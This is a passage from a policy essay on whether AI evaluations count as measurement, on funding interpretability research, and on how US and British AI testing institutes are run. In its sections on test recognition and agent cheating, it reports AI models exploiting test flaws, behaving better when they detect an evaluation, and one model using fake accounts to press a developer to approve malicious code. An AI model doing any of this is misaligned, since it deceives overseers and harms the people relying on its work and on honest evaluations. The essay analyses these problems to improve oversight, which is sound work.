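Secrecy does not always prevent a standard's adoption. Americans used DES for more than two decades despite the rumours, and when it became too weak, NIST recommended running it three times in succession. Because of the secrecy, however, outsiders could not tell whether an unexplained design choice strengthened a standard, as the tables in DES did, or sabotaged it, as the suspect constants in Dual_EC_DRBG may have done.

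Suspicion also spread to standards with no known fault. The NSA had generated 15 elliptic curves that NIST recommends for digital signatures. During the 2014 review, NIST could confirm that the published procedure and starting values produced some of the curves, but it could not confirm how many starting values the NSA had tried before choosing. An agency that knew of a secret weakness could in principle have tried starting values until one produced a weak curve. NIST knew of no working attack on the curves, but it could not rule out that the NSA had done this.

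These cases do not isolate the effect of secrecy. AES had longer keys than DES, and the US government relaxed its export controls on encryption in 2000, which would have helped any new standard abroad. Dual_EC_DRBG had a technical defect as well as a suspicious origin. Still, NIST handled AES and Dual_EC_DRBG during some of the same years, so how it developed them explains their reputations better than a general change in attitudes to the government does.

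AES also shows that a standards body can use an intelligence agency's expertise without asking the public to trust the agency. Anyone can attack a published cipher and report the result. This safeguard would be much weaker for a secret test of an unreleased AI model, because outsiders would have neither the model nor the test.

Secrecy can also keep a country from profiting from its own discoveries. British government researchers invented public-key encryption, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, by the early 1970s. Leech and colleagues note that the British agency suppressed the discovery, and researchers at Stanford and MIT then made it independently. Some of them founded RSA, and the new industry grew up in the United States.

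## Whether AI evaluations qualify as measurements

The PTR could certify a resistance coil because physicists had already agreed on the ohm, and any well-equipped laboratory could check the result. Officials who compare AI testing centres with the measurement institutes assume that AI evaluations can reach a similar standard. A metrologist would want a defined quantity, a test that measures it, a stated uncertainty, agreement between laboratories and a shared reference. Some narrow tests come close. The word error rate of speech software is clearly defined, and two laboratories testing the same software on the same recordings should get nearly the same figure. Tests of reasoning, safety or general ability are much further from that standard. Keller and colleagues admit that many evaluations lack even a precise statement of what they measured.

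### Defining the quantity

The broadest survey of current practice is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025). Its authors searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models. The reviewers divided each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve word problems from school mathematics, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones.

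About 78 per cent of the papers defined the phenomenon their benchmark measured. The reviewers considered 48 per cent of those definitions open to dispute, especially for qualities such as "harmlessness". Only about two-fifths of all the benchmarks therefore measured something with a widely accepted definition. The reviewers' judgements were also fairly rough, as agreement between two reviewers of the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

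A government can settle some disputes about definitions by choosing one, as the United States did with the gallon. The old gallons were all volumes, so a merchant could convert one into another. But two definitions of reasoning may describe different abilities, in which case scores based on one cannot be converted into scores based on the other.

### Whether the test captures it

Even with a good definition, a benchmark can lack construct validity because its questions are unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics examination that bans calculators. Such an examination uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score does not predict how well it handles larger numbers. More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on items that were easy to obtain, and fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. Just over half of the papers offered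 any evidence of construct validity.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, looked for evidence of validity in benchmark scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two tests of reasoning should rank the models in much the same order, and should agree less with a test of bias. Social scientists call these properties convergent and discriminant validity. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research, a co-author, was among those who had already argued for applying them to AI.

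Benchmarks of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly with each other. Benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and other capabilities often agreed as strongly with benchmarks of a different concept as with benchmarks of the same one. In some cases, question format explained the agreement between two benchmarks better than the concept did.

The benchmarks may still be valid. Two safety tests may disagree because each captures a different but real aspect of safety, and tests of knowledge and reasoning may agree because some models are better at both. Such explanations fit less well for BBQ-accuracy, which scores answers to questions about social groups and is supposed to measure bias. Its rankings matched those of reasoning tests more closely than those of other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that it is often the only bias benchmark in the reports that accompany new commercial models.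 A developer could therefore report progress against bias when its model had only become better at reasoning. The study left out tasks that take more than one exchange with the model, so it offers little guidance on tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools.

### The uncertainty of a score

Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The basic calculation is short. Suppose a model correctly answers 400 of 500 independent questions. For a score p on n questions:

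standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n] = √[0.8 × 0.2 / 500] ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 76.5 to 83.5 per cent.

Questions often come in groups, such as five about the same passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get all five wrong, so each extra question adds less information than an independent one would. If the groups have m questions each, and answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With a correlation of 0.3:

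1.79 × √[1 + 4 × 0.3] ≈ 2.7 percentage points

Grouped this way, the 500 questions give only as much information as about 227 independent ones, which can change the outcome of a comparison. If a rival model scored 85 per cent on a different set of 500 similar questions, its lead would just pass the usual test of statistical significance if the questions were independent, but not if they came in these groups.

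Both standard errors treat the questions as a sample from a larger population. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises its February 2026 publication AI 800-3, calls performance on that population generalized accuracy, and performance on the fixed set of questions benchmark accuracy. If a model gets the same 400 of 500 questions right every time, its benchmark accuracy is 80 per cent with no uncertainty, but its generalized accuracy still has a standard error of 1.8 points. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company that wants to use a model on its own questions usually needs to know generalized accuracy.

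NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a statistical technique that estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. When NIST tried the technique on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, the confidence intervals for generalized accuracy were narrower than with simpler methods, though the technique requires more assumptions. It also separates two kinds of variation that can't be seen in an average. One group of models scored about 83 per cent both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. But on the logic questions, the models were more likely to answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, which matters to a user who can ask only once.

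None of these techniques can detect whether a test measures the wrong thing. A benchmark meant to measure bias could have 50,000 questions and a tiny standard error but measure reasoning instead.

### Agreement between laboratories

Two laboratories can give a model identical questions and report different scores, because the result also depends on the wording of the prompt, the settings for generating answers and the rules for scoring them. For agents, it also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tries each new model on a small set of tasks and then chooses a scaffold to suit it. This helps to show what the model can do, but a laboratory that uses a different scaffold is in effect testing a different system.

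NIST has started to standardise the simpler tests. In January 2026 its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide to choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. In July an international network of government AI institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), completed guidance that builds on the draft, with advice on making evaluations comparable, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

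The network's document, NAAIMES (2026), does not cover the interpretation of results. It also excludes evaluations of agents, which are the evaluations governments most need for today's models. Many of its practices apply to agents, but it leaves them out because designing the scaffold and setting up the sandbox (the isolated computer environment for the test) raise further problems. A guide also can't show that laboratories get consistent results. To check that, several laboratories have to test the same model, as institutes from several countries have begun to do.

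### Human working time as a reference

METR's time horizon is the nearest thing AI has to a unit of ability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model would succeed on half its attempts. The model itself usually needs much less time.

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times per task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

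chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t / h)ᵝ]

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, h is the model's time horizon and β determines how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. For a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1, the chance is 80 per cent on half-hour tasks.

The horizon is an average over very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its professionals lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on a project, so an experienced employee might finish a two-hour task in its suite faster.

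How well human time works as a reference depends on the people METR hired. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carries the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a ten-hour horizon might be four hours or 23. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If METR's human times were all too long by the same proportion, every horizon would be wrong but the rate of progress would be unaffected. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

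Equal multiples of human time do not represent equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes but rose steadily on longer tasks. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Similarly, NIST found that question writers' difficulty labels in a science benchmark were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for models.

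An AI laboratory cannot calibrate the human completion times behind its time-horizon estimates, because no institute keeps a standard set of such times. By contrast, an industrial laboratory in 1900 could send its resistance coil to the national standards institute in Charlottenburg and get a correction for it.

### Leaked questions, outgrown tests and test recognition

An AI model may score higher on an evaluation if its developer has seen the questions, a problem that does not arise when weighing a piece of iron. The risk grows when researchers reuse test data, and about 43 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used data from earlier ones. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation avoids this by using exclusive data, and will begin with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But keeping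 the questions secret makes the results harder to check. Canada's AI safety institute recommends a compromise in which evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive test data.

Agents can also raise their scores by exploiting flaws in the test. NIST (2026) mentions research by CAISI on agents' attempts to cheat. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for runs in which a model got credit without doing the task as intended.

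Like physical instruments, METR's set of tasks has an upper limit, but the time horizons it measures double every few months. When models succeed at nearly all the tasks, few failures remain from which to estimate where the curve crosses 50 per cent. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates also become more sensitive to small choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent, and those of earlier models fell by less. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

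METR has since added longer tasks, but calibrating them takes a lot of human labor. One human attempt at a 30-hour task takes most of a working week, and several people have to try it before the average is reasonably reliable.

Test recognition is the most serious problem for safety evaluations, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during an evaluation by UK AISI, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about whether this was due to improved training or the models' awareness of the evaluation. A government can hardly rely on a good score as evidence of safety if two expert organisations can't agree on what it means. Anthropic's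 *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a partial precedent from physical testing. Their software detected the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution only then. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Evaluators could likewise monitor AI models in use, but Keller and colleagues say evaluators often neglect to test models after release. Monitoring also detects a harm only after it has happened, which is too late if the harm must never happen. Evidence from a model's internal workings might help show whether it has detected a test.

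### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show the limits of the evaluation methods of the time. Anthropic claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said METR's best guess was that this was right, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

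This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although METR says there were no redactions and none of the conclusions changed.

METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from early November, considers the danger that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR had much more access this time, including to extensive unpublished data. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Evaluations are of limited use for early warning if they can't show whether a model has crossed the threshold.

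A safety argument that depends on limited capabilities also needs frequent renewal. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. The best public models had reached 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation. Human completion times become less informative as a reference once models outperform the people being timed.

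METR also tests models on tasks that call for judgement, which computers cannot mark automatically. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that long time horizons on software tasks do not carry over directly to tasks that call for judgement. However, the results depend on human graders, and other experts may disagree with METR's staff about which evaluations are useful.

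Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks outsiders ask too much of such reviews. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra wants independent evaluators to investigate and publish as much evidence as possible, because the companies' claims are too vague to verify.

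### Early thermometers and the search for a unit

Defenders of AI evaluation can reply that thermometry once had many of the same faults. Eighteenth-century instrument makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer and divided the distance between them evenly. Mercury and alcohol thermometers made this way disagreed in the middle of the range because the two liquids expand differently as they warm. Nobody could tell which was right without a better thermometer.

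In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way round this by comparing thermometers of the same type. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, but air thermometers agreed closely even when they contained air of different densities, so Regnault trusted air thermometers. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that did not depend on any particular substance. The PTR was relying on more than a century of such work when it began to calibrate thermometers by the thousand.

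Recent AI research closely resembles this work in places. Desai and colleagues had no trusted benchmark to compare the others against, so they looked for agreement among them, much as Regnault did with thermometers. Fithian found that difficulty rises unevenly with human time, much as a liquid expands unevenly as it warms. Researchers can correct a scale for this unevenness once they know its shape.

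Thermometry succeeded partly because temperature is a single quantity. If two objects are each in thermal equilibrium with a third, they are in equilibrium with each other, so all good thermometers put objects in the same order. AI models may have no such order. If one is better at law and another at programming, their overall ranking depends on how many questions of each kind the test includes. Even where benchmarks rank models correctly, a rise from 80 to 90 per cent may represent a much larger or smaller gain in ability than a rise from 40 to 50. METR itself expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

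General AI capability will probably never have a unit like the kelvin, but many uses of AI don't need one. A hospital can measure how often a diagnostic tool misses a particular disease in patients like its own without defining intelligence. It is harder to measure whether a model would misbehave when it detects no monitoring, because the model may detect the test itself. Neither a narrower definition nor a larger sample removes that problem.

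AI evaluation is still an immature field, which strengthens one argument for public funding, because Swann found the case for such funding strongest in measurement research. But that immaturity also makes the returns of the older institutes a poor guide to the returns on AI testing, because most of NPL's estimated value comes from calibrations and AI evaluators do not yet have a shared reference to calibrate against.

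## The case for funding interpretability as a national advantage

An AI model that recognises a safety test can behave well until the test is over. Interpretability research might avoid this problem by letting researchers read a model's internal calculations instead of relying on its behaviour alone. In 2025 several American researchers and think tanks told the US government that such research would also put the country ahead of its rivals.

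In March 2025, while the White House was collecting advice for its AI Action Plan, Bau, McGrath and colleagues wrote in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* that "dominance in AI will come from achieving interpretability". They compared AI with medicine, where the leading companies design drugs using knowledge of genes and chemistry instead of guessing. They also cited AOL, which was worth $350 billion when it controlled millions of people's access to the internet, but then lost out to companies such as Google that made the web's contents easier to find and understand.

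These analogies prove little. Google organised other people's web pages, which is a different skill from explaining a neural network's calculations, and doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it worked. Bau and colleagues also had a stake in the matter. Bau runs the National Deep Inference Fabric, a computing facility for which they requested public money, and two of the other three had co-founded organisations that build interpretability tools.

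The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from June 2025, goes further into how the advantage would arise. The Federation recalls a warning from the National Security Commission on AI in 2021 that leaders will not adopt unpredictable systems, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, adds that more reliable models would make American firms the world's preferred suppliers. Put together, the argument has four steps:

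1. Researchers find out why AI models behave as they do.
2. Developers use this knowledge to make models more reliable, or at least to learn where they are unreliable.
3. Hospitals, banks and armed forces then give AI work that they would not have trusted it with before.
4. The United States becomes richer and stronger relative to other countries.

### Finding concepts inside a model

A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, then recalculates the list many times before it chooses the next word. Each number is the activation of one artificial neuron. Researchers found some neurons in image models that responded to a single thing, such as a car wheel, but most neurons in language models respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. According to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a model can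 learn more if it stores more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

An invented example with two neurons and three concepts shows how it works:

dogs = (1, 0)  law = (−0.5, 0.87)  rain = (−0.5, −0.87)

A text about dogs produces the activations (1, 0). We can check for a concept by multiplying its two numbers by the corresponding activations and adding the results. This gives 1 for dogs and −0.5 for both law and rain, so the text is about dogs. The second neuron means very little on its own, since it is positive for law and negative for rain. If a text involves all three concepts equally, the activations cancel out and the information is lost. Superposition still works because most concepts are absent from most texts.

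In a real model nobody knows the concepts or their numbers in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to recover them. It converts the model's activations x into a much longer list of features f, then tries to rebuild the activations from the features:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make the following quantity as small as possible:

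|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the features)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features. If the weight λ is too low, the features stay jumbled, and if it is too high, the autoencoder discards information. When the balance is right, a few active features describe each piece of text. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Anthropic has used another AI model to do part of this work.

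Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the company had found at most about 3 per cent of them. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

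More recently, researchers have traced circuits, which are groups of features that act on each other. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Dallas, which activates one for Texas. The Texas feature then combines with "capital" to produce Austin. If this explanation is right, replacing the Texas feature with one for California should change the answer to Sacramento. This test provides stronger evidence than a correlation between a feature and an answer. When Amodei wrote the essay, researchers had traced only a few circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

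Anthropic has also tried using interpretability tools to find faults in models. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of the tools. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was a flaw to find, and Amodei does not report how much the tools improved their chances. Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei thought a dependable "MRI for AI" was likely within five to ten years.

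### Disappointing results

In March 2025, a month before Amodei's essay, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders. A simple baseline had worked better than the autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) cites this result and argues that a decade of work on the inner mechanisms of AI models has produced almost nothing of lasting use.

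Their other examples include tools meant to highlight the parts of a picture behind an image-recognition model's decision. In 2020 researchers found that the highlighting barely changed when they replaced layers of the model with random numbers. In 2021 researchers found that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in one dataset but to quite different sentences in another. In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that handled a single task, and their explanation held up less well when the task's format changed slightly. The Chinchilla study is especially discouraging for governments, because inspectors could not routinely use a method that takes experts months for each task.

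Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that a short explanation exists. A large model's parameters fill terabytes, while a person can absorb perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte. The explanation would therefore have to compress the model by a factor of about a billion, and the unusual cases that cause accidents would be among the first details lost. Bau and colleagues are much more optimistic. They point out that researchers can inspect every calculation in a model, and conclude that with the right tools "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach". As evidence, they cite researchers who extracted new chess concepts from DeepMind's AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

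Neither side has proved its case. Access to every calculation makes experiments easy, but it does not guarantee that anyone can understand the result. The compression argument applies to explaining a whole model, and researchers may be able to find a particular fault without doing that. The AlphaZero work suggests that useful partial explanations are possible, at least for board games.

Losing unusual cases is a more serious problem, because a safety monitor has to catch rare events. Suppose, with invented figures, that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. A few impressive examples of traced circuits give no information about either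 error rate.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would still fund some research on models' internals. They prefer representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks has worked on that looks for patterns across many neurons instead of tracing individual mechanisms. Researchers have used it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge. Representation engineering is also interpretability in the broad sense that most funders use, so the dispute is largely over which methods to fund.

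By 2026 the US government had accepted much of the criticism. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the guide for universities applying to the government's main interpretability programme, states that "interpretability methods do not currently scale". DARPA drew up its list of research problems after a workshop with eight leading AI companies and more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. It wants automated methods, but warns that these may produce fluent but wrong explanations, which would make operators trust a system too much. It also wants benchmarks for the explanations, so interpretability both needs measurement science and contributes to it.

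### From explanation to high-stakes use

The Federation of American Scientists hopes that interpretability will help developers correct faults in a model as well as understand them, by updating outdated facts, removing memorised secrets and blocking prompts that bypass its safeguards. Developers can already edit facts and remove knowledge, but doing so tends to make the model worse at other things. The Federation expects that a better understanding of how models store knowledge will reduce this damage, which is reasonable but not yet established.

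Some potential users do need explanations. Amodei cites mortgage lending, where lenders can't use opaque models because the law requires them to explain their decisions. A faithful account of why a model refused a loan would open that market, but a plausible, false one would mislead the applicant and the regulator.

Buyers often accept good test results in place of an explanation of how a system works. The State Department chose its face recognition software partly for its measured accuracy, without needing an account of the network's internal features. DARPA's guide described AI as already entering "warfighting functions" when interpretability methods did not scale. Military adoption has gone ahead despite this lack of understanding, though it may have been slower as a result.

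Interpretability is most useful where behavioural tests fall short, such as when a model recognises that it is being tested. It had not yet solved this problem in October 2026. Anthropic had worked on interpretability since its early days, but METR's review that month still relied mainly on the limited capabilities of Anthropic's models. Better tools might also reveal dangers that lead a government to withdraw a system. Finding those dangers would be a good use of public money, but withdrawing the system would reduce adoption.

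On its *AI Forge* web page, DARPA "hypothesizes", rather than asserts, that shared research can speed up the use of AI by industry and government. An agency could test this by giving some of its operators interpretability tools and others only ordinary test results, then comparing how often each group relies on the AI system when the system is right and when it is wrong.

### Who keeps the gain

Foreign developers can use published interpretability research as freely as American ones. The Institute for Progress concedes the same about public goods such as open datasets, and adds that most users can switch between models at very little cost. Vivek Chilukuri makes a similar point about research data in *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the Action Plan from the Center for a New American Security. The Institute argues that reliability can still make American models "sticky". Governments and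 large organisations take a long time to choose a supplier, so they may keep the first reliable model they build into their systems. A one-year lead could then bring many years of orders. The Institute does not estimate how often this happens, but its argument is the most plausible account of how published research could give one country a lasting advantage.

The rules of AI Forge do little to keep results in the United States. GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, explains in *About AI Forge* that only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and that other foreign researchers can take part with approval. But projects should release their results under a permissive open-source licence, which allows anyone to use them. American companies may still learn of the results sooner because the programme brings them together with the researchers, much as Eric Brewer heard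 of a TREC formula by being at Berkeley.

It is also unclear how much of this research needs public money. Watney (2023) told Congress in *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?* that private companies naturally spend less time on understanding their models in general than on finding commercial applications. Less than two years later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would use interpretability to create a "unique advantage" in industries that value explanations, and urged competitors to invest more if they did not want this to happen. Anthropic evidently believes that some interpretability research is worth funding with its own money, and Swann's case for public money would not cover that research.

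Companies also publish some of their work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, so competitors are willing to collaborate on at least the basic questions. Government funding for the same questions may only replace private spending. The case is stronger for work that companies have little reason to do, such as independent checks on their claims or methods for tracing a military system's failures without access to its internals. DARPA makes this argument for AI Forge, saying that problems specific to national security lack an immediate commercial payoff.

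Amodei's case for a national lead reverses Bau's reasoning, because it treats the lead as a way to gain time for interpretability. Amodei wants the United States to use export controls on chips to get one or two years ahead of China, and then to "spend" part of that lead on getting interpretability to work before building more powerful AI. If the two countries drew level, he expects that neither could risk slowing down.

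### Access to large models

Commercial AI services usually give users only text, but interpretability researchers need the activations that produced it. Bau and colleagues complained in 2025 that American researchers were studying R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because OpenAI had not opened the internals of its own. They concluded that China had taken the lead in the latest interpretability work. That conclusion is debatable, since American researchers were learning from a model that a Chinese company had paid to develop and given away.

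A downloadable model can still be too big for a university department to run. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so running it requires several expensive chips. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers share one copy. A researcher writes code specifying which activations to read or change, and NDIF runs it alongside the model on its own machines and returns the results.

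Northeastern University (2024) announced in May that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had given it $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). According to NSF, academics had no comparable facility at the time. Northeastern's partner is the DeltaAI computing cluster at the University of Illinois, according to the award summary on HigherGov. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists models including Llama-3.1-405B and gpt-oss-20B, an open model that OpenAI released after Bau's complaint.

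Bau and colleagues want closed AI companies to adopt the same system. The parameters would stay on the company's computers, and the company could monitor what researchers did and limit how much they downloaded. The model would be much harder to copy than if the company published it. NDIF has shown that the method works for open models, whose parameters are already public and so don't need protecting from theft. Companies would have to decide whether to trust it with models that are very expensive to train. If they refused, the government would have to pay them or require them to take part.

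AI Forge promises universities access to frontier-scale models and computing power. In its first cycle, it offered this access through cloud services, and each team estimated the computing time or model credits it would need. Credits that buy only a model's answers would be of little use for tracing features inside it. Amodei thinks academics can do much of the interpretability work without huge computing resources. That is true of developing methods, but the Chinchilla study suggests that researchers also have to test them on large models before anyone relies on them.

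### Ways to pay for the research

AI Forge is a joint programme of DARPA and the NSF, in collaboration with the US AI testing centre. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information from universities. The request, as quoted by a consultancy, described projects costing from $750,000 to $3 million or more, but GovSignals gives the first cycle's limit as $1.5 million per project, excluding computing. Even twenty projects at that limit would cost $30 million, less than 1 per cent of what the government spent on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025.

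Interpretability receives only part of this money. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine research challenges for the second cycle, two in interpretability and the rest in control, security against attacks, and assurance. Each project lasts 12 months, which is short for a field that its leading advocate expected to need five to ten years. The NSF has also announced $100 million for regional AI infrastructure hubs, but these are meant to support science in general.

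Britain's AI Security Institute also gives research grants. The country's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has favoured a different technical approach. Its Safeguarded AI programme seeks mathematical proof that a system will stay within set limits, and such a proof might not require a full explanation of the model.

Advocates of interpretability have proposed several other ways to spend public money:

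| Instrument | What the funder pays for | Sum or precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Research, whether or not it succeeds | $9 million for NDIF |
| Prize | A solution to a set problem | The $1 million ARC Prize for an open-source model with human-level abstract reasoning |
| Advance market commitment | A product that meets criteria fixed beforehand | $1.5 billion promised in 2009 for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries |
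| Research agreement | Joint work with a company or laboratory | The flexible "other transaction" contracts that Congress authorised for the NSF and NIST in the CHIPS and Science Act |
| Procurement preference | Systems that the government needs anyway | The Action Plan's proposal to buy language models only from developers that keep them free from "top-down ideological bias" |

The Institute for Progress' *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025) calls for an interpretability effort as ambitious as the Human Genome Project. Unlike the geneticists, who knew what a finished genome would look like, interpretability researchers have no agreed endpoint. The Institute recognises that they also do not agree on which methods will work, so it recommends prizes and advance market commitments. These let competing teams choose their own methods and cost the government little if all of them fail. The teams have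 to pay for the research first, so these instruments suit companies better than university departments.

Both instruments also need a fair test of success. Vaccine buyers can specify the diseases and the dose, but nobody can yet specify an interpretable model as clearly. Organisers could run a contest based on Anthropic's exercise with planted flaws, hiding flaws in some models but not others and scoring teams on the flaws they find and their false alarms. A control group with no interpretability tools would show how much the tools help. Good results would still leave some doubt, because flaws that arise by accident in training may be harder to find than planted ones.

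Research agreements suit problems that involve secret information or closed models. The Federation wants agencies to use these agreements to attack AI systems intended for high-stakes work, then have interpretability specialists investigate the weaknesses. The government could require access to a model's internals as a condition of the agreement, which it cannot do through an ordinary university grant.

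Procurement preference would reward interpretability commercially, but it is the policy agencies are least ready to use. The Federation suggests that agencies count a lack of understanding as a cost when they compare bids. If an opaque system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one costs $11 million, a $2 million penalty for opacity would reverse the choice. Nobody has a sound basis for setting that penalty, and the Federation admits that ranking systems by interpretability is difficult for now. An agency that tried it today would risk paying extra for explanations that are convincing but inaccurate.

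## How the United States and Britain fund and organise AI testing

To buy the more reliable of two AI models, a government agency needs someone who can compare them. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to do this work around the time of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Both institutes test models before release, but only if the companies consent. Britain gives its institute about eight times as much money, although American companies own most of the leading models.

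### Two institutes without a statute

The US AI Safety Institute began in November 2023 as part of NIST, under President Joe Biden. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign AI, according to the Institute for Progress. Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News reports that "super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI.

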